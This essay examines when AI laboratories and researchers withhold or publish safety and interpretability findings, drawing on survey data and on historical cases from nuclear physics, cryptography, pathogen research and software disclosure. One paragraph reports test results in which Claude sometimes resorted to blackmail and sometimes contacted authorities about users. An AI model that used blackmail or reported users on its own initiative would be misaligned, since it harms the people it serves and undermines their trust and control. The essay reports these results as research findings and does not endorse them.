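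Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from some publication decisions than from others. Suppose that a company that cares only about safety and one that cares only about profit would each withhold 40% of the findings that could strengthen other people's models. Learning that a company withheld such a finding gives an outsider no new reason to think it is either kind. Now suppose that the safety-minded company would withhold 2% of findings that are harmless but embarrassing, and the profit-minded company 20%. If an outsider who thought the two kinds equally likely learns that a company withheld one of these findings, they should now think it ten times as likely to care only about profit as only about safety.

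The reported decision on the Gemini paper is therefore more revealing than the six-month embargo. If the paper mostly compared existing models, it is hard to see how publishing it would have helped anyone build a stronger model. But the evidence comes from unnamed researchers, some of whom had left the company, and DeepMind may have had doubts about the paper's quality that these researchers didn't mention.

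It would also help to know what a company does with a finding it withholds. If the junior employee's company decides her finding is too dangerous to publish and then uses it to build a stronger model, it evidently didn't consider the danger serious enough to give up the benefit. The company might reply that it is more careful than its competitors and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. That argument is hard to refute, but a company that cared only about profit would also want people to believe it. Sharing the finding in confidence with safety researchers at other companies would be better evidence that the company was concerned about safety, because a company that wanted an advantage would be reluctant to share it.

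A company can also show good faith by publishing results that hurt it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests and would sometimes contact the authorities about a user's apparent crimes. One commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought the press had punished the company for being the only one to publish such research. Another thought Anthropic had presented contacting the authorities as a desirable feature, but a third pointed out that Anthropic had called such behaviour a concerning extreme in its report. Deciding to publish such results is some evidence of a sincere policy, though Anthropic is known for careful safety research, so publishing them may also help its reputation.

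The most serious gap is that outsiders don't know what a company has withheld. The post suggests comparing how often companies publish safety research and other research over time. A fall in both might only mean that everyone was busy, while a fall in safety papers alone would be more suspicious. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had stopped publishing safety research or stopped doing it. The post also suggests letting auditors see unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors could check whether the company recorded its reasons for withholding work at the time, and whether it applied them equally to embarrassing and flattering findings.

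### When an employee disagrees

Conjecture's policy gave more power to employees who wanted caution than to those who wanted openness. Any member of a project could block its release, and anyone could ask for a new project to be secret. But someone who thought that a secret finding should come out had to persuade every other member and the coordinator. She then had to persuade the members again, along with the outside reviewers, before it could become public. If she failed, the policy gave her nobody to appeal to. This fits the view that wrongly releasing a finding is worse than wrongly delaying it, but it also means that one colleague with a bad reason could keep a useful safety finding from everyone else.

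Raising an objection internally may achieve little if managers don't have to answer it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the company, describes trying to change a decision about a military contract. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and methods of oversight, which experts in the relevant law praised. Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it first, but the senior staff never replied. Google signed the contract a few weeks later, and Turner, who learned of it from a group chat, resigned. This is his account, and the case was not about publication, but a researcher who challenged a decision to withhold a paper might also get no reply.

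An employee who resigns no longer has to take part in something she thinks is wrong, and a company that loses enough good researchers may reconsider. El Balad reports that one former DeepMind researcher said being unable to publish amounts to the end of a research career. But resigning doesn't make the finding public. Her duty of confidentiality normally continues after she leaves, and it is hard to impress a new employer with work she can't show.

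She could still criticise the company's decisions in general terms, unless her contract forbids this as well. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a dispute at Google DeepMind in Britain in autumn 2026 over contracts that barred some researchers from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had complained about the clause through a formal whistleblowing procedure in September and nothing had changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work and posted the clause publicly.

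On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later, Google said that it had removed the post-employment restriction from its contracts for new staff. It did not change existing contracts. Google also said that employees could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels.

British law gives whistleblowers some protection. An employer can't use a contract to stop a worker from disclosing information if the worker reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime or a risk to health and safety. If the junior employee's finding revealed a dangerous fault in a product, she might qualify. She probably wouldn't if she only thought other safety researchers could use it. One of the DeepMind employees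 doubted that the ban on criticism was enforceable but thought it would intimidate people anyway.

A company may have a good safety reason to stop an employee from describing a hazardous finding. It is much harder to find a safety reason to stop her from saying that the company withholds too much or never explains why, since she can say either without revealing any of the finding. A company that wants outsiders to believe its secrecy is for safety could therefore drop its bans on criticism and keep its confidentiality rules.

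## When the wider field decides

An employee who thinks her company withholds too much, or too little, may want the field to decide. The field includes groups outside any company's control, and its members together know more than any one of them. But it has no list of members, so before it can vote, someone has to decide who may take part, and that choice can determine the result.

### Who gets a vote

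Bostrom and colleagues base their voting rule on who is able to act, which here means the groups that have the finding and could publish it. One advantage is that such people are often fairly easy to identify. In interpretability, even finding them may be difficult, since the junior employee doesn't know the university group exists.

Bostrom and colleagues point out a more serious problem. People who decided early that something was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to do it, so the vote leaves them out. This would happen in interpretability if researchers followed Casper's and Nanda's advice to avoid projects that would do harm if published. Suppose 20 groups could have pursued the junior employee's question. Twelve thought the answer would be too dangerous to publish and worked on something else. The other eight found the answer, and six of them want to publish it. A vote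 among the eight would be six to two in favour of publishing, but a vote among all 20 would be 14 to six against. It isn't obvious which vote is better. The twelve haven't seen the finding and might change their minds if they did, but the eight have spent months on it and would like something to show for their work.

Another option is to give a vote only to those who agree to be bound by the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project, a deliberate attempt to change the climate, that would affect the whole world. Four agree to accept a majority vote among the five. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept such votes in future.

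If the other four nations are evenly split, the fifth nation's vote gives the project a three-to-two majority. Excluding that nation leaves no majority, so the other four hold back. Excluding one of five groups with an unpublished finding would achieve less, because that group could release the finding alone and make the others' restraint pointless. Excluding it may be fair, but this protects the finding only if the group cares enough about voting on later findings to accept the rule.

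There is also a moral case for giving everyone affected a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but nearly all of the millions of people affected are against. A vote among the three seems hard to justify. In Ellsberg's case, the wider group might have favoured action, since, as Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013, the people who might have valued the leak most had no access to the documents. Limiting the vote to those able to act would therefore have favoured secrecy there, whereas it favoured publication among the 20 groups.

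A compromise would be to include everyone competent to judge, whether or not they could publish the finding themselves. This would let in outside safety researchers and keep out people who couldn't follow the argument. But someone would have to set the standard of competence, and a committee of interpretability researchers might well set it so that mostly interpretability researchers passed.

### Five opinions from 2023

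The five opinions in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* give some idea of how specialists might vote.

Richard thought it clearly good to publish almost everything. He suspected that objectors were mostly following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities and had not estimated how much harm publication would do. He was sceptical of adopting new moral rules for such a complex decision. Casper thought that much mechanistic interpretability work might not matter to engineers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback was already changing the world.

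Lucius expected the danger to come later. He thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. He guessed that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2, a 2019 model, by hand and without any training. Anyone who understood that much could probably build much stronger models. He therefore wanted confidentiality agreements in place early, even if they rested only on honour, because setting them up later could take up time when it was scarcest.

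Nanda wanted a large field that included academics and people excited about capabilities. He accepted that this made "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. Soares wanted a closed community whose members would promise not to use its results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely.

If these five had voted on a typical result in 2023, perhaps four would have chosen to publish it. Richard and Nanda clearly favoured publication, Casper saw little risk in much of the work, and Lucius thought the field was too weak to do much damage. But the vote would not have shown that they disagreed about the future. Lucius wanted the field to prepare for a result that should not be published, and the group would never have had to consider that while voting on harmless papers.

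### Disagreements that a vote can settle

Some of these differences are about facts. One of the post's commenters thought that knowledge useful for alignment can't be separated from knowledge useful for capabilities, just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. Nanda also expected the two to be correlated, but was interested in whether some lines of research advance capabilities much more than others. On current practice, one commenter thought researchers overestimate the benefits of publishing widely, while another thought interpretability researchers publish too little for wide audiences. Combining many people's estimates could help answer these questions if their errors are at least partly independent.

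Other disagreements are about values. Someone who thinks it is wrong to contribute at all to a dangerous technology can agree with Richard about every consequence of a paper and still vote against publishing it. Nanda was willing to accept some help to capabilities in exchange for a large field, but nobody can determine how much help is too much just by estimating it.

People often don't know whether they disagree about facts or values. One way to find out is to have them assume the same facts and see whether they still disagree. A commenter asked whether people would publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in easily understood terms, or keep it private for a while. Someone who saw faster interpretability research as the main benefit of publishing called the case unclear, because the tool would leave little research to speed up. This person's support for publication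 apparently depended on the current state of the field, whereas someone who valued openness for its own sake would have found it easier to favour publishing the tool.

### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

Three years earlier, in *Needed*, Kosoy (2020) had asked her fellow alignment researchers to work out a common policy. She argued that it was unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve the problem alone, since doing so takes knowledge of how research progresses as well as technical knowledge. Some organisations might have had internal policies, but as far as she knew they didn't discuss or coordinate them. Even if each policy was reasonable by itself, the combination could be bad for everyone.

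She wanted alignment researchers to hold a public debate that would lead to a consensus, or at least to a range of reasonable policies. The debate should cover which results to publish, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with a dangerous result, including which small circle should see it and which experiments were acceptable. She expected most results to be public as long as no single group was likely to build safe AGI by itself. A group that could do so would have stronger reasons for secrecy.

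One commenter on Kosoy's post imagined a race between alignment and capabilities, each of which has to reach some unknown threshold. The commenter proposed that researchers should publish a result if its ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress is better than that of all future research. By this criterion, even a result that helps capabilities more than alignment can be worth publishing.

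A reply pointed out that it matters whether the comparison includes the researcher's own work. Suppose the rest of the world adds 10 units of capabilities and 1 unit of alignment each year, and AI becomes dangerous at 100 units of capabilities. A careful group adds another unit of alignment each year and nothing to capabilities. AI then becomes dangerous after ten years, when the world has 20 units of alignment. Suppose the group also has a result worth 1 unit of alignment and 9 of capabilities. Its ratio of alignment to capabilities, 1 to 9, is slightly better than the rest of the world's 1 to 10. But if the group publishes, AI becomes dangerous after 9.1 years, with only 2 × 9.1 + 1 = 19.2 units of alignment. Publishing takes away most of a year in which the group would have done better work. The result should be compared with the ratio for all research combined, which is 1 to 5 when the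 group's own work is included.

A researcher could hardly find these numbers alone, which supports Kosoy's case for working on the problem together. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write useful rules in advance, because new insights are by definition hard to foresee. Someone replied that researchers could at least rate a result by how practical and surprising it was, and by how far it supplied a missing ingredient of powerful AI. But a list of the missing ingredients might itself be an information hazard, and keeping it secret would make the policy much harder for other researchers to debate or adopt.

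The sharpest disagreement was about whom to consult. A commenter argued that people affected by guidelines need to help write them, and that outside pressure makes researchers defensive about their work. It would be unwise for safety researchers to decide among themselves what to withhold, since this would affect the wider machine learning community, which did much of the work in question.

Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for other interested alignment researchers, not for the whole of machine learning. She thought most of what the wider machine learning community did was actively harmful, and she wanted to withhold results from that community. She didn't expect its members to accept her guidelines, was mostly uninterested in their views, and thought persuading them was a job for someone else.

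Each position makes sense for a different decision. Kosoy doesn't need a stranger's consent to keep her own results private, and asking people how to hide something from them would be self-defeating. But if alignment researchers wanted the university group to withhold its results too, they would be expecting it to follow a policy it had no part in writing. Kosoy's guidelines can bind only those who choose to follow them, so they can't give alignment researchers authority over the rest of the field.

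### What researchers worry about

More recent evidence partly supports Kosoy's view that most AI researchers don't share her assumptions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a June and July 2024 survey of people who had written AI papers. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave answers about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at about 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. Nearly 4% were most worried that AI systems are black boxes, which is a reason to want more interpretability research in public.

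Someone could take existential risk seriously and still worry more about something else, so these figures don't show that 97% of AI researchers dismiss it. Only about 4% of the people invited responded, and opinions may have changed since 2024. But a vote across machine learning would probably give much less weight to the danger Soares and Kosoy had in mind than a vote among alignment researchers would.

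Including the public might make the vote more cautious again. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The comparison is rough, because the survey of researchers was international and neither group was judging interpretability papers. Disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the three harms that both groups most often expected.

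Researchers who don't share Kosoy's fears may still accept some form of review. In an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, a strong majority thought the field's institutions should assess work for potential harms before publication. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of an AI association, 77% of whom prioritised building systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Support for review doesn't settle what reviewers should look for. A reviewer worried about misinformation might approve a method that makes models more truthful and more powerful, which is the kind of paper Kosoy might want to hold back.

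### Openness and deference

Without a body to hold votes, researchers can only follow informal norms. Under a norm of openness by default, they publish unless they have a specific reason not to. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued by analogy that a physicist who thinks a particular line of work could produce a bomb should perhaps keep it quiet, but that withholding physics in general because of a vague connection with bombs would achieve little. The norm is easy to follow and requires no list of members. But each author still judges whether her own reason is specific enough, so the most optimistic author still decides for everyone.

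The opposite norm is to defer to whoever considers the information most dangerous. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, proposed a limited version, asking researchers to keep such information secret when someone confides it to them, even if they think the worry is misplaced. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous if widely known. Alignment researchers have very different ideas about how AI might cause a disaster. Somebody is probably close to the truth, but their view may look absurd to nearly everyone else. If researchers repeat whatever they consider harmless, either the truly dangerous information gets out or people stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

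Taken literally, this would let a stranger forbid someone to talk about birds, so Ruthenis added an exception for anything that people already knew or later discovered through their own research. If the junior employee told the university group about her finding in confidence, the group would have to keep quiet, but it could publish if it later reached the same result independently. Confiding in the group would therefore not make publication much more likely. Ruthenis acknowledged that a hint might lead people to a discovery that they then mistook for their own.

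One reader objected to a broader version of the norm. If Alice tells someone about her own research, the reader saw no reason why that person should have to keep quiet because Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it is dangerous. Ruthenis clarified that only the opinion of the person who shared the information counts. The obligation also ends when the listener would have learned the information anyway, so if the university group would have reached the finding in three months, it has to keep quiet for three months. But the group has to estimate the date itself, and it has an obvious motive to choose an early one.

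The broader version would give every worried person in the field a veto. Under the earlier assumptions, a veto shared by ten groups blocks more than four in five good papers, and a larger field would contain more people like Bob. Ruthenis's version avoids this because it binds only people who have been told a secret. It still makes mistaken worries harder to correct, because a listener who thinks a supposedly dangerous idea is worthless can't publish a rebuttal. Beren's experience of people guarding ideas already in the literature suggests this could happen quite often.

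The two norms are compatible if researchers publish their own work by default and keep other people's secrets. Keeping each other's secrets would make it easier to ask for advice before publishing, because researchers could show a worrying result to someone who disagreed with them without losing control of it. It would not stop them from publishing their own harmful results.

### No members and few sanctions

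Kosoy accepted that nobody could enforce her policy. She expected at most "soft enforcement", in which people who promised to follow it would earn more trust, and the most trusted would see unpublished results and take part in decisions. This gives researchers some reason to comply, especially newcomers, who may badly need access to a trusted circle. The incentive is weakest for the people whose publications could matter most, because the head of a large laboratory has plenty of unpublished results of her own and can manage without that access.

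One commenter preferred to offer "guidance, options, and resources" because authors who disliked a policy would publish elsewhere. The commenter suggested, among other things, a list of trusted people who would give feedback in confidence. This would help worried authors without requiring the field to agree on its membership or rules, but it would not affect authors who weren't worried.

If only cautious researchers withhold their results, others soon publish the same ones. In the earlier model of rediscovery, ten groups each find a result at a rate of 0.2 a year and publish it when they do, so it becomes public after six months on average. If three of the groups adopt a rule of secrecy, the average wait rises to between eight and nine months. It rises to one year if five adopt the rule, and to five years if nine do. The benefit of a voluntary rule therefore comes mostly from persuading the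 last few groups, who are probably the hardest to persuade.

In the meantime, the groups that publish will get the citations and attract most of the recruits, so the cautious ones may lose influence over the field's norms. The field's growth could also weaken their influence, even if nobody changed their mind. An academic who commented on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* wanted to recruit aggressively from machine learning, physics and mathematics. The commenter expected these recruits to prefer work useful for both safety and capabilities, and thought that recruiting them successfully would weaken the influence of LessWrong's norms on publication. It would therefore be hard to have both Nanda's large field and Soares's closed community.

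### Who gains from a shared norm

Even a norm that most of the field followed could do harm by helping already powerful groups act together, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example of the mafia cartel. Suppose the five largest AI companies each agreed not to publish interpretability findings without the others' consent. They might want to prevent a catastrophe, but smaller companies and universities would lose access to findings the five could still use.

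*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), on AI systems that do research, describes a similar tension. It accepts that restricting access to capable AI concentrates power and that broad access could help people find countermeasures sooner. For some dangers, such as biological ones, attackers may still gain more from openness than defenders do. Anyone deciding whether to publish therefore has to weigh the concentration of power that secrecy causes against the danger of the particular finding. For most interpretability results, where the danger is uncertain and a few companies own the strongest models, the concentration of power could easily be the greater harm.

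A norm that only restricted publication would reward the companies with the most unpublished research. Soares's proposal partly addresses this, because members of his community would also promise not to use their shared results to advance capabilities. Secrecy would then give them no commercial advantage. The promise would be hard to check, though, because outsiders can't see how a company uses a finding internally. A company that supported secrecy but rejected the promise would still reveal something about its motives.

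## How other sciences divided the decision

In 1939 a few physicists tried to set up a closed community whose members would share results only with one another, as Soares later wished for. They failed, and tried again a year later with more success. Cryptographers, biologists and software security researchers have divided the decision in other ways.

### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939, nobody knew whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others and sustain a chain reaction. If it did, someone might be able to build a bomb. Any laboratory that measured the neutrons could publish the result, and nobody had the authority to stop it.

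*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) draws on private papers and interviews to reconstruct a disagreement over keeping fission work secret. At Columbia University, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both wanted to be careful, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he believed was working on the same problem. He said some physicists might want to restrict publication, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

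The Columbia group had independently found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. By Szilard's account, Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released. They referred the question to George Pegram, the senior physicist who handled the group's administration, and he took some time over it.

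Szilard and his friends used that time to recruit other laboratories. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to help. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

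Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late. When asked again, he cabled that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish. Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published as well. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

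Joliot refused partly because he had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. If others published first, his group would lose credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news service had just reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced the French result. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Smyth's official American history from 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead attributes the refusal to an American journal having printed one letter before all the Americans had joined. Weart's account is probably better, because he had the cables and the recollections of Joliot's team.

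The pact needed every laboratory's consent, so in practice any laboratory able to publish could decide for all of them by refusing. Joliot assumed that others would soon publish whatever he withheld, but he was largely mistaken. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was running a similar experiment, and it had already asked its journal to delay publication. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

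### Graphite and the review committee

Physicists in America kept publishing for about another year. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Then he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement that Fermi and Anderson had made of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The absorption was very low, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could make a reactor work. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the number secret. Fermi still disagreed with secrecy, but he complied.

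German scientists made the same measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is about as strong a case for withholding a result as one could find, but it depended on a mistake that Pegram couldn't have foreseen when he decided to withhold it. If the German measurement had been right, withholding the result would have gained only a few months.

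Researchers didn't always recognise that their own papers were dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, predicted that a reactor would produce a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of the same process but hadn't connected it with fission.

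By then a more formal arrangement was under way. The government had declined to censor anyone, and in April an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee within the National Research Council, a scientific body independent of the armed forces. Smyth dates the proposal to April and Weart to around the beginning of June, but their accounts of how the committee worked largely agree. Journal editors sent Breit fission papers they had doubts about publishing, and he circulated them to a subcommittee of six and told the editors its decisions. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

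Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on fission, although it had no legal power. Its rules were still nominally in force in June 1945, but by then most physicists were doing war work and hardly anyone was submitting papers.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed a few editors to cooperate instead of every laboratory. Authors also had less to lose, since they could expect credit later. The war probably mattered more than either. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so an American committee could keep a secret that it couldn't have kept alone in 1939. An interpretability researcher whose paper a journal refused could post it online the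 same day.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s, academics began publishing powerful new methods of encryption, which the agency feared foreign governments would use. The agency had legal control over its own secrets, but the academics had developed their methods without access to them.

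The US government's first attempts to restrain academic cryptographers went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the engineering society that published much of their work that they might be breaking the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman, a professor there and one of the cryptographers concerned, that he could legally publish but that the university couldn't go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman presented his students' work for them at a symposium that October, and the government took no action. The Patent Office also imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, who faced up to two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

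Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but it had no chance in Congress, which left voluntary cooperation. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the study group that worked out the terms. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had neither sought nor received security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

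Under the scheme they recommended, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even if the committee agreed with the NSA, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the scheme. He thought it hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

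The NSA's review of papers worked smoothly at first. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, which it resolved with the authors. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that the NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received. The article is about a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who had moved to Xerox. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, while the NSA said it had no record of reviewing it. A colleague who had read the paper for Merkle gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

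In a post explaining his decision, Gilmore argued that the bureaucracy had no legal power to restrict people who followed the published rules. Merkle said he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Xerox decided not to sue, and Gilmore could not face criminal charges. The scheme could give the NSA influence over authors and their employers, but neither authors nor employers could control a reader who opposed it. If the NSA was right about the paper, this is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

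Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review process lasted a decade and then collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had already doubted that it would suit larger fields. In 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewer was also an expert user of the research. Interpretability is much bigger. Goodfire alone listed 17 pieces of research in less than half of 2026. The expert users of interpretability research are mostly AI companies, which compete with one another and with many of the authors.

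The NSA probably wouldn't have made better decisions with more power. Inman later said that the damage to intelligence had been smaller than he feared, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. By 2014 he was as worried about protecting private computer systems as Hellman had been in the 1970s. The agency also reviewed grant proposals, and it approved one from Ron Rivest that was too general to show where the work would lead. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, a method that by 2014 secured most encrypted internet traffic. An internal NSA history suggests that the agency would have tried to block the grant if it had foreseen the result.

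The researchers weren't impartial either. Hellman admitted that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and listened to his ego, because he thought he would never have a bigger impact on society. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that someone who has made a breakthrough naturally wants people to know about it. His point applies to any author, including one who was right, as Hellman seems to have been.

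### Pathogen research

Biologists first put much of this responsibility on journal editors. In 2003 a group of editors and scientists agreed in a joint statement that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit, and should then ask for changes or reject it. An editor's decision applied only to her own journal, so an author could submit the paper to another.

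A harder case came in 2011, when two research teams submitted papers about making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. The US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. In 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and further information, reversed its position and supported publication, and the journals published both papers. Because the board had new material to consider, the reversal doesn't show that either recommendation was careless. But the board could only advise, and the teams had already done the experiments before it reviewed the papers, so the most it could hope to restrict was how the work was described.

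American policy now puts most of the decision earlier, when researchers apply for funding. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order issued the day before required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. The administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

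The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society. These consequences can include an information hazard. Research that only might have such results can still receive money, but several parties have to consider it first:

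- The lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls into either category.
- If it might, a committee of at least five experts at her institution works with her to weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan for reducing the risks.
- A single national review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
- The funding agency decides.

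A researcher whose project turns out to be dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This rule partly addresses the problem in Rivest's case, that reviewers can't always tell from a proposal what the research will find. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The national body may check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects are harmless.

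The rules on publication are much weaker. Journals should consider setting up a review procedure for such papers, and editors "could consider" reviewing them more strictly. A researcher's risk plan may require her to tell a journal about the work before submitting it. Otherwise, authors and editors decide what to publish.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The executive order's suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous projects continues until the new system is in place. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill, and "who chooses who sits at the table." Under the policy, the funding agencies set up the national body, which must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body may therefore be independent of the researchers it reviews, but its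 independence from the government is less clear.

This kind of control depends on who pays for the research. The government only encourages institutions that receive no federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. The junior employee's company pays for its own interpretability work, so the threat of losing a grant would have little effect on it. The policy also requires someone to recognise a dangerous project before it starts, which is easier for a project to alter a virus than for one to find out how a network keeps track of instructions.

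### Software flaws

Someone who discovers a security flaw in a program can usually publish it at any time. By custom, she first tells the company that makes the program and gives it time to fix the flaw before she publishes. If she has set a deadline, the company can ask for more time, but she doesn't need its permission to publish. One AI researcher interviewed for a 2020 paper on publication put the usual delay at only about a month.

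The deadline matters because it determines what happens if nobody acts. Under Breit's committee, a doubtful paper stayed unpublished until the committee cleared it. With a software flaw, the finder publishes once the deadline passes, so the vendor has a reason to hurry and can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring her.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this custom makes sense for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch usually removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically over the internet. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers might well find one without help.

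Computer security's custom of disclosing flaws works badly when no patch is available. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective defence short of giving up master keys. Fixing the flaw would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the norms of his own field.

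AI researchers borrowed the same norms in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from computer security. Two students at Brown University replicated the model to show that attackers could do the same, and the chief scientist of Salesforce argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had adopted these ideas without checking that the conditions they depended on held for AI.

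### Does a publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing how much a publication helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people who would prevent the misuse. Attackers gain little from a result they would have discovered anyway or can't understand or apply. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to find it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and whether it can spread easily. This comparison covers only security, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

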